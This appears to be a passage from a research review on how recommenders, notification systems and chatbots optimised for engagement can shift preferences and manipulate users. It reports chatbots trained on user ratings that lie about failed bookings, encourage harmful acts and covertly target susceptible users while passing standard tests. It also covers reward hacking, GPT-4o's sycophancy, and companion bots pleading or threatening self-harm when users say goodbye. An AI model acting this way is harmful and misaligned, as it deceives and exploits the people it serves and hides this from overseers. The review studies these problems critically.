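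LinkedIn was already using reinforcement learning when Ocejo and colleagues tried a decision transformer, a model that learns from recorded histories which actions preceded which rewards. The operator specifies a high future reward, and the model outputs the action that usually preceded a reward that high. The decision transformer produced 0.72% more sessions than the older system.

On Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, software also decides when it will next consider sending a notification. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded the software when a user became active and penalized it when a user turned notifications off. In live tests, active days rose by 0.28% and the rate at which people turned notifications off fell by 1.9%. The system brought people back slightly more often while apparently annoying them less, which is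 the best argument for building one. Zhang and colleagues trained it with penalties of many sizes, so ByteDance can change how much annoyance counts without retraining it.

Language models have also let companies move beyond fixed lists of messages. At Kuaishou, another Chinese video app, staff could write only a few thousand notifications a day for its public videos. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several versions for each video, in styles such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. A smaller model, called a reward model, then selected the version with the most predicted clicks. The team had trained it on small live tests in which different users got different messages about the same video, and it correctly identified the better-performing message in a pair about 74% of the time.

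The click rate rose by 14.1% on the messages that the new system replaced, though the number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. Suspenseful messages worked best for 11.8% of videos, emotional ones for 10.8% and practical ones for 9%, so dramatic messages didn't always attract the most clicks.

Bie and colleagues also tried training the writing model directly on the reward model's scores, but decided not to use that method. Celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, so this kind of training can push a model to add them even when they are not in the video. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

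*PushDualGen* (2026) describes a newer Kuaishou system that chooses the video as well as writing the message and trains daily on new click records. In a 14-day test covering about 150 million users, the system got 0.43% more clicks than the existing service. Across the industry, *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) found reported click-rate gains of 1% to 14.5%, with the largest gains where the old templates were crudest. It also notes that companies often change other parts of the system at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain came from the wording.

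A company that runs a video app or a social network is more or less selling its users' visits, while visits to a tutor are supposed to help students learn.

### Thirty days with the Spanish tutor

In this made-up example, cue A brings the user back with probability 0.6 each day. Cue B does so with probability 0.5 for the first seven days and 0.8 after that, because the user has started to care about the streak. The user learns ten words in a session after cue A but six in a session after cue B, because after cue B they often do the shortest lesson that will save the streak.

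Over 30 days, cue A produces 30 × 0.6 = 18 sessions on average. Cue B produces 7 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.8 = 21.9. The better cue depends on what the system counts and for how long:

| What the system counts | Cue A | Cue B | Better cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on the first day | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Sessions over 7 days | 4.2 | 3.5 | A |
| Sessions over 30 days | 18 | 21.9 | B |
| Words learned over 30 days | 180 | about 131 | A |

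A system that maximises sessions one day at a time, or a company that runs a week-long test, will pick cue A. Cue B moves ahead on day 11, so a system that maximises sessions over 30 days will pick cue B, and the user will learn roughly 49 fewer words.

Cue B produces more sessions than cue A only because it changes the user's preferences, so that the user now wants to keep the streak going. If the probability had stayed at 0.5, cue B would have produced 15 sessions, three fewer than cue A. Nobody has to intend this change, and the software doesn't need to represent the user's wishes. It only has to try both cues on enough people for long enough to find that one leads to more sessions. The user ends up with fewer words under cue B, and people disagree about whether this can be manipulation when nobody intended it.

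Limiting a system to looking one day ahead doesn't fully protect users. From day eight, cue B, the streak warning, is the better choice even for a single day, by 0.8 to 0.6. Such a system wouldn't normally send the seven warnings in a row needed to reach that point. But if the user had already received them because of an experiment or a default setting, the system would keep sending them.

If sessions after cue B taught more than about 8.2 words each, cue B would also teach more over the month, and the streak would look like a good idea. The assumed jump to 0.8 is large for an ordinary user, since few of GitHub's developers ever built up a long streak. Perhaps only a few people would change as much as this user, in which case the system can gain by learning who they are.

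### Preference shifts in a simulated feed

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the same incentive in a content feed. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers simulated users whose preferences they could observe at any time. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and different directions stood for different kinds of content. The users started with similar preferences and gradually shifted towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lay in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

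The researchers compared a "myopic" recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 and the myopic one 5.71. The long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes away from their starting point and concentrated them in one part of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

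Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by users' initial tastes. The myopic recommender's score fell to 1.99. The long-horizon recommender's feed was more engaging, but its score fell to −0.08, meaning that its users got nothing out of it by those initial tastes.

The team deliberately designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting people's tastes, and they note that real products may not work that way. The experiment therefore can't show how common such shifts are, but it does show that ordinary training for engagement can produce them when the recommender can gain from them.

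### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can learn from its users in much the same way. Developers collect conversations that users have rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and train the model to give more responses like the ones users approved of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some people approve of things that are bad for them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, over several rounds on ratings from simulated users.

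In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that produced an error. The simulated travellers couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of going. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

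In those experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to use details about each person to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This still happened when users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

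A tutor trained this way might send cue C only to lonely users. Its average ratings would look fine, and so would most conversations that anyone checked. Williams and colleagues had this problem with their own model. Using standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It isn't clear how far such reasoning reflects what produces an answer, but this result suggests that asking a chatbot why it sent a cue won't establish whether the cue was manipulative.

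Other language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. They also tried training over longer interactions of up to ten steps, but it became too unstable to show whether slower forms of manipulation would emerge. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward a chatbot for harmful responses. That seems easy to believe, but real feedback is much messier than the simulated kind, and the targeting might be weaker with real users.

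### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with real users five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

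OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals rate them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

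Some simple arithmetic shows how an extra signal can have that effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average:

total = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A user of the Spanish tutor writes a paragraph full of mistakes. An honest correction scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. Warm praise that mentions only one of the mistakes scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and quality 0.8, the correction has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight rises to 0.4, the praise has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68. The praise scores higher whenever approval's weight is more than a third. This can happen without anyone asking for flattery, even if every user rated the tutor honestly.

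Most of OpenAI's pre-release checks looked good. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and in it the company blamed a combination of changes rather than the ratings alone. OpenAI didn't separate their effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. It also didn't report whether the model treated susceptible users differently, although OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. The episode supports the general worry about approval ratings, but it doesn't test what Williams and colleagues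 found about targeting.

### Changing the reward

Rewarding a better signal may only change how the system goes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions. In a live test, a moderately trained version got 9.7% more of these reactions than the original, and the most heavily trained version got 28% more. But the heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye. If the company had rewarded minutes of use instead, the chatbot would have had an incentive to prolong conversations, and cue C would have been a natural result.

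Training on direct feedback from users prevents a system from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't help when users' reactions are a poor guide to their interests, as they were for the travellers who gave good ratings for imaginary bookings. Some engineers nevertheless think direct feedback is the solution. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that real feedback reflects real preferences and so is harder to hack than a reward model's predictions. In its tests, training on real feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model.

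Companies can also subtract points for signs of annoyance, as ByteDance does when people switch off notifications. This should discourage pestering, but probably not cue B, because someone who dreads losing a 120-day streak is unlikely to turn off the reminder that helps them keep it.

Another approach is to check a quick reward against a slower outcome. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) did this for notifications on a large online marketplace. The company wanted users to convert within 30 days, meaning to make a purchase or booking or take a similar step, but its system learned from a same-day signal. The messages that scored best on that signal tended to have the lowest conversion rates, even though users who scored well on it were more likely to convert later.

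This can happen because keen customers both respond to messages and buy things, whichever message they get. Their behaviour doesn't show whether a particular message makes people more likely to buy. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing rewards across messages as well as across users. They had only five messages to compare, so they treat their result as a warning rather than proof. In a follow-up test, a one-day reward would again have favoured messages that did poorly later. The company switched to a reward that had passed the checks but saw no overall improvement, apparently because the messages were too alike for the choice to matter much.

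An AI system also learns more slowly when outcomes take longer to arrive. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, a bandit algorithm whose rewards arrived 14 days late still hadn't settled on a good policy after 60 days. A tutor that could only check after six months whether its user could hold a conversation would learn almost nothing from that user in time to help them.

Developers can filter the training data instead. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began steering people away from making them, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them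 might have thought the problem was fixed.

Carroll and colleagues tried to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes. They added a penalty so that it had to choose content that suited the user's current tastes, the user's starting tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. The random feed is the kind of baseline that *Constructive Alignment* calls for. With this penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score by users' starting tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that the paper calls slight. That is less engagement than the myopic recommender achieved without any penalty, and few companies would voluntarily accept such a drop.

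The penalty also worked when the researchers estimated users' preferences from past choices, as a real company would have to. The estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but they gave the unpenalised one a combined score of 7.17, about twice its actual score of 3.36.

A baseline for the Spanish tutor would be harder to choose. A tutor that sent cues at random would still send some streak warnings, and the user might come to care about the streak anyway. Using the user's initial preferences as the baseline would be worse, because it would penalise the tutor for getting someone interested in Lorca.

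After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense as a remedy for flattery, which may please people today and disappoint them later, but it could make preference shifts more likely. In the 30-day example, the system picks cue B because it looks further ahead. Asking the user on day 30 might not reveal the problem, and it isn't obvious whether to judge the outcome by the user's preferences on that day or at signup.

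OpenAI also said it would now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the numbers from user tests looked good. That gives more say to people like the testers who had doubts about the April update, although they had not specifically identified sycophancy.

It may be better to reward a tutor for progress towards the goal the user named at the start. If the imaginary tutor maximised words learned, it would pick cue A whether it counted them over one day or thirty. But word counts can be a poor measure too, since a system could raise them quickly by teaching an English speaker familiar words such as *hotel*, *taxi* and *chocolate*.

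## Game elements, praise and appeals to stay in chatbots

Outsiders usually can't see what a company trains its chatbot to maximise, so they have to study what the chatbot sends. Researchers have found that popular companion apps reward daily visits, track the "relationship" in levels and often answer a goodbye with a plea to stay. In experiments, such pleas kept people chatting a little longer without making them enjoy it more. The evidence on general assistants such as ChatGPT is thinner and mostly concerns flattery. It is unclear how often these practices lead to addiction, and some lonely users say companion apps have helped them.

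### Game elements in five companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship with a customisable character. Their results describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

One researcher followed a script in each app and recorded the screen. The script covered signing up, creating a character, trying all the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancelling. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two members of the team independently reviewed the later recordings and marked every dark pattern. They counted a design as a dark pattern if it benefited the designer at the user's expense, whatever the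 designer intended.

The team marked 87 dark patterns in how the apps give information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory, and another 100 in how the apps present choices. About half of those 100 made one option more prominent than another, often with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny X for declining. The team put a further 89 in an open category for patterns its questions had missed.

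These totals are a poor guide to which app is worst, because a tiny X counts once and so does a slot machine. Replika had 50 dark patterns in the information and choice categories and Linky had 34, but Linky uses game elements much more heavily:

| Game element | Apps that use it |
|---|---|
| Levels for the relationship with a character | Linky, Paradot, Replika |
| In-app currency for the first visit each day | Linky, Paradot, Replika |
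| In-app currency for turning on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
| In-app currency for trying particular features | HiWaifu, Linky, Paradot |
| Leaderboards of users | Linky |
| Slot-machine games and random card draws | Linky |

The relationship levels closely resemble the Spanish tutor's cue C, which promised a new "friendship level" to a user trying to leave. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level with a character. Higher levels in these apps unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

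The daily rewards resemble streaks but seem gentler, since Rauh and colleagues don't report that a missed day resets anything. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users see subscription offers whenever they collect it. Its card draws are fully variable rewards, because the user spends currency without knowing whether the card will be common or rare.

Linky also rewards users for turning on notifications, then sends dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, a user has to find at least four settings on two screens. Because a nudge is supposed to be easy to avoid, these notifications hardly count as nudges.

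Nomi has no games, levels or shop. But when the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's made the most direct appeal: "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Replika's character asked why the user wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's walked away, slightly reproachfully, and Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank face. One reply per app can't show how each usually responds, but judging a companion app by its game elements alone would miss appeals like Nomi's.

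The annotators disagreed about what counted as a dark pattern on 6% of items on average, and on 12% in the open category. These disagreements remained after each pair had met to compare notes, so their first impressions may have differed more. Some were about when a common design becomes a dark pattern, such as currency for inviting friends or features locked behind a level. Others were about whether there was anything wrong at all, as when a character thanked the user for a purchase. Thanking a customer isn't manipulative in a shop, but it may be when the character claims to be the user's girlfriend.

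Rauh and colleagues argue that gamification contradicts the apps' claims to help people practise realistic social interaction. Their criticism seems right for someone who wants the practice, because human friends don't award points. The contradiction matters less to someone who wants an interactive romance story and knows that they are getting one.

The audit covered only a new user's experience, not whatever the higher levels unlock. It also didn't measure how users respond. The team searched 13,984 app-store reviews for complaints and comments that matched what it had seen and found similar differences between the apps, though people who write reviews may not be typical users.

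### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on how users respond is about appeals to stay, which don't require game elements. Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, and two co-authors studied these appeals in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps say goodbye before leaving. An app therefore often receives a signal that a user is about to leave while it can still reply, which a video feed usually doesn't.

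The researchers then held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the reply. PolyBuzz sent a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellbeing, never did. The study's best-known figure, 37%, covers only the other five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

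In the main experiment, 1,161 paid participants talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a made-up exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

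| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
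| Says that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60 and the time spent by about 80 seconds. The claim of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the message counts, and the ratio is so large partly because people who received the neutral reply wrote almost nothing.

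Much of the extra conversation came from people still trying to leave, though a company that counts messages would record it as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. In 43% the participant replied politely, sometimes to reassure the chatbot ("You take care of yourself too").

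The researchers attribute the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Angry participants sent more messages but didn't stay longer, probably because they were telling Jessie off. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint at something unsaid made participants more curious than a neutral farewell did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more.

The evidence that enjoyment didn't rise is fairly convincing, but the evidence that curiosity was the main cause of the extra time is weaker. Curiosity, as the questionnaire measured it, explained only six or seven seconds of that time. Politeness may explain some of the rest, because it is rude to leave just after someone says they have one more thing to tell you.

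The same experiment found no difference in how well the hint worked after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so people apparently don't need to feel close to a chatbot for the hint to affect them. However, everyone in these experiments said goodbye because a researcher had told them to. The effect might be weaker for people who have their own reason to leave, such as a train to catch, and stronger for people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

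The risk to the company depends on the tactic. People said they would be much more likely to quit an app whose chatbot grabbed their arm or told them "I exist solely for you". They were also more likely to say they would criticise it to others and to think it deserved to be sued. The hint at something unsaid had no clear effect on these ratings, so a company could drop the needy and threatening replies and keep the hint, which works best. But participants were rating a fictional app, and nobody knows how many would really have quit.

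A summary of the research De Freitas presented in April 2026 repeats the main results and puts the share of manipulative replies at "over one-third". It adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they notice an attempt to manipulate them. But De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of appeal. The participants who read it on a page did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it may be easier to spot when a researcher is asking about it.

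It isn't known why the apps send these replies. Training for engagement, a developer's instructions or a character written to be clingy could each produce them. The most effective kind made up only about 6% of replies on the five apps, and one would expect more of it if companies had carefully tuned the replies to make users stay longer. Some of the pleading may come from the chatbot imitating romantic fiction.

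### Longer relationships with chatbots

Conversations with Jessie lasted less than half an hour. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots for between one month and two years. All were 18 to 25 when the relationship began. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, including messages from the chatbots.

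Participants said their companions ended every turn with a question. A woman who had used Replika recalled, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me." *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which tested Replika with simulated users, found that curiosity was the emotion its replies expressed most often. The paper suggests that this draws users out and keeps them engaged. That is plausible, but people who are interested in each other ask questions too. Chen and Hiniker argue that loving partners don't end every turn with one.

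The companions also asked users to look after them. When one woman said good morning, her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept promising that she did. Karpas compares companion apps to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults grew attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

One participant's chatbot companion would block her after an argument. She used up her daily free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay for more. This is similar to charging people to repair a broken streak.

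One woman said that when she tried to leave a jealous companion chatbot on Character.AI, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She said she was now afraid to try another such relationship.

That chatbot was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything the company did to keep people using the app. Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but no one can tell from chat histories what a designer intended. Their recommendation that companions should let people end a relationship, whatever character they are playing, is easier to accept.

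A study of 16 people can show that these things happen and what they are like for the user, but not how common they are, especially since the researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which conversations to share.

Some participants valued the same features that worried the researchers. One participant with autism paid $40 for a companion that claimed to be autistic too, and thought it was worth it because it helped his mental health. A woman travelling alone said she felt less lonely when her companion invented a story about a local restaurant, which was a real place that she later found.

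### Follow-up questions, awards and praise in general assistants

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had relationships with general assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. One told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. ChatGPT replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it altogether once his life improved. So a general assistant can make the same appeals as a companion app, at least when the user treats it as a partner, but this doesn't show how it responds to someone who wants help with a task such as a spreadsheet.

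Grok falls between the two kinds of product because its maker, xAI, has put companion characters inside a general assistant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the Grok app reportedly carried an age rating of 12 and over on iPhones when xAI introduced the characters. Users have also described an "affection" score that rises as they chat. This sounds like the relationship levels in Replika and Paradot, but Rauh and colleagues didn't include Grok, so there is less evidence about how the score works.

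Ordinary assistants often end an answer by offering to do something else. These offers are hard to judge because a good one saves the user from thinking of the next step. If someone asks the Spanish tutor to explain the past tense, an offer of five practice sentences is probably helpful. But a promise to reveal "the one mistake almost everyone makes" uses the same trick as Jessie's "one more thing", since the tutor could have included the mistake in its answer.

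Assistants have also begun to contact users first. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which researches topics overnight, drawing on the user's past chats, and delivers updates in the morning. At the end of that year it offered users a summary of their year with ChatGPT, including awards based on how they had used it. These awards are a game element that rewards use rather than achievement, but because they come only once a year, they can't do much to shape daily use. OpenAI has also added a nudge to pause, with ChatGPT suggesting breaks during long sessions since August 2025.

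Researchers have tested praise more thoroughly than any other cue in general assistants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

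Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar with political topics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and led them to think more highly of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and those that challenged them as biased.

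These experiments are stronger evidence against flattery than the farewell experiments are against appeals to stay, because they show a change in people's judgement rather than an extra minute of chat. They also show why approval ratings can't detect the problem. The evidence on reliance is more limited, because people said they would use the flattering chatbot again, but the researchers didn't follow them for months to see whether they did.

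One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described how such reliance might develop. She told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do" because it protected her from getting hurt. After that, she trusted the companion more and asked for its judgement more often.

### Attachment, addiction and loneliness

Research hasn't established that game elements, praise and appeals to stay make people addicted to chatbots. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of how people use and depend on conversational AI, and rated the evidence from 16 as weaker and from the other six as moderate. Yan worked alone and doesn't present the review as systematic, so someone else might grade a few of the studies differently, but many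 ratings would have to change for the evidence to be strong.

Researchers measure different things under the name "AI dependence". According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires on it are adapted from older ones about social media, smartphones or the internet. Some may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who would struggle to work without an assistant could then score about the same as someone who can't sleep without a goodnight message from a chatbot.

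"Attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. *Human-AI attachment* lists the classical requirements: the person seeks the other out when upset, finds comfort in them, gains the confidence to explore, and feels distress at separation. Enjoying a chatbot's company every evening wouldn't meet these requirements, and high engagement doesn't prove that a user does. Some Replika users do appear to behave this way.

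Some users believe their chatbot use is a problem. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 online posts about teenagers' chatbot use. The researchers found all six signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and a growing need for more. Teenagers who can stop easily have little reason to post about it, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

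Studies have also found benefits. De Freitas told Karpas that his team began studying farewells after earlier work in which chatbots made people feel less lonely. *Human 2.0?* summarises interviews with 21 Replika users, in which people said their companions eased loneliness and were always available, but could become addictive.

The effects may depend on how much people use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how long to chat, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in the scoping review on mental health harms, found that the link between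 chatbot use and loneliness runs in both directions.

The effect of AI companions on loneliness probably also depends on the person. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 users of AI companions and found that how lonely people form intimate bonds with them varies with age and attachment style. An average effect on loneliness could therefore hide differences between people who do well and people who do badly.

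The doubts about addiction and the benefits for lonely people don't settle whether an appeal to stay is acceptable. Jessie's hint worked after five minutes, on people who almost certainly weren't addicted to her. A companion can also ease loneliness without pleading when someone leaves. Flourish never pleaded in 200 farewells, although the audit didn't test how well it helps with loneliness.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used Replika for support while preparing for an exam. Afterwards she felt she no longer needed it and decided to delete the app, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later to find her old chats for the study, it told her it had missed her.

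## Dark-pattern taxonomies and legal tests

Designers and regulators already have names for some of the tactics companion apps use when a user tries to leave. Researchers have been listing manipulative designs since 2010, and the term "dark pattern" now appears in law. The lists cover cue C, the Spanish tutor's affectionate appeal to stay, fairly well. They are inconsistent on cue B, the streak warning, because a streak can help one person and harm another. The main laws either require proof of serious harm or cover only certain products, so ordinary streaks and most farewell appeals are probably legal under all of them.

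### What the taxonomies classify

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 to describe tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to do, such as buying or signing up for something. His list grew to twelve types, most of them named after what happens to the user. In "bait and switch", the user sets out to do one thing and something else happens. In "confirmshaming", the button for declining an offer is worded to make the user feel guilty, as in "No, I don't want to save money."

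In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues collected examples of dark patterns that people had posted on Twitter and sorted them by the designer's strategy into five groups: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference (favouring some options over others) and forced action (making users do one thing before they can do another).

Other researchers and several regulators then produced their own lists, often with new names for old patterns. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten of these lists into 64 types on three levels, which range from general strategies that could appear in any product to specific designs that an inspector could look for on a screen. The paper describes a dark pattern as a design that impairs people's ability to make free and informed choices "regardless of the designer's intent". This wording suits AI systems because a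 bandit algorithm can settle on a guilt-inducing reminder without anyone choosing it.

*Dark Patterns in the Design of Games* (Zagal, Björk and Lewis, 2013) is an older taxonomy and the closest to gamified nudges. It sorts patterns by what the player loses: time, money or social standing. One of the time-wasting patterns, "playing by appointment", looks a lot like a streak. In the farming game FarmVille, crops wither if the player doesn't harvest them soon enough, usually within a day, so players have to plan their days around the game. Unlike Gray's team, Zagal and colleagues made intent part of the definition. They define a dark pattern as one that a designer uses on purpose to give players a bad experience, against their interests and probably without their consent.

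*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) compared 19 definitions of dark patterns and found no common core. Eight didn't mention the designer's role, and ten didn't mention benefit or harm. Some lists of dark patterns included examples that didn't fit their own definitions. Confirmshaming, for example, is annoying, but it is hard to see how it tricks users.

Mathur and colleagues describe dark patterns by six attributes. A design may put unequal burdens on the user's options, remove options, treat some groups of users worse than others, hide how it influences people, create false beliefs, or withhold information. They also suggest four reasons for objecting to a design: it makes the user worse off, makes society worse off, undermines a legal rule, or interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves. Researchers should say which reason they have in mind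 and then measure that effect. The choice matters for streaks, because a streak that pressures a tired person into practising Spanish may leave them better off but less free.

### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can do much of this through wording alone. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, adapted the earlier lists to language models and revised the result against 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. They arrived at eleven patterns in five categories:

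- **Content and belief:** agreeing with whatever the user thinks, and steering the user politically.
- **Engagement and behaviour:** padding out conversations, flattering excessively, and simulating emotional or sexual intimacy.
- **Decision and outcome:** favouring particular brands, and posing as an authority.
- **Privacy:** asking unprompted personal questions, and building a profile of the user from the conversation.
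- **Transparency:** hiding where information came from, and hiding how the model reached its answer.

Shi and colleagues define these patterns as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Good teachers also routinely steer people towards new beliefs and behaviour, so the definition depends almost entirely on the word "manipulative". Elsewhere they give a more useful criterion, that the system predictably moves users away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests. When the Spanish tutor's user started, their stated interest was to hold a conversation within six months.

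To find out whether people notice these patterns, the team interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30. Each participant read eleven short scenarios, each with two replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative and which one the participant preferred.

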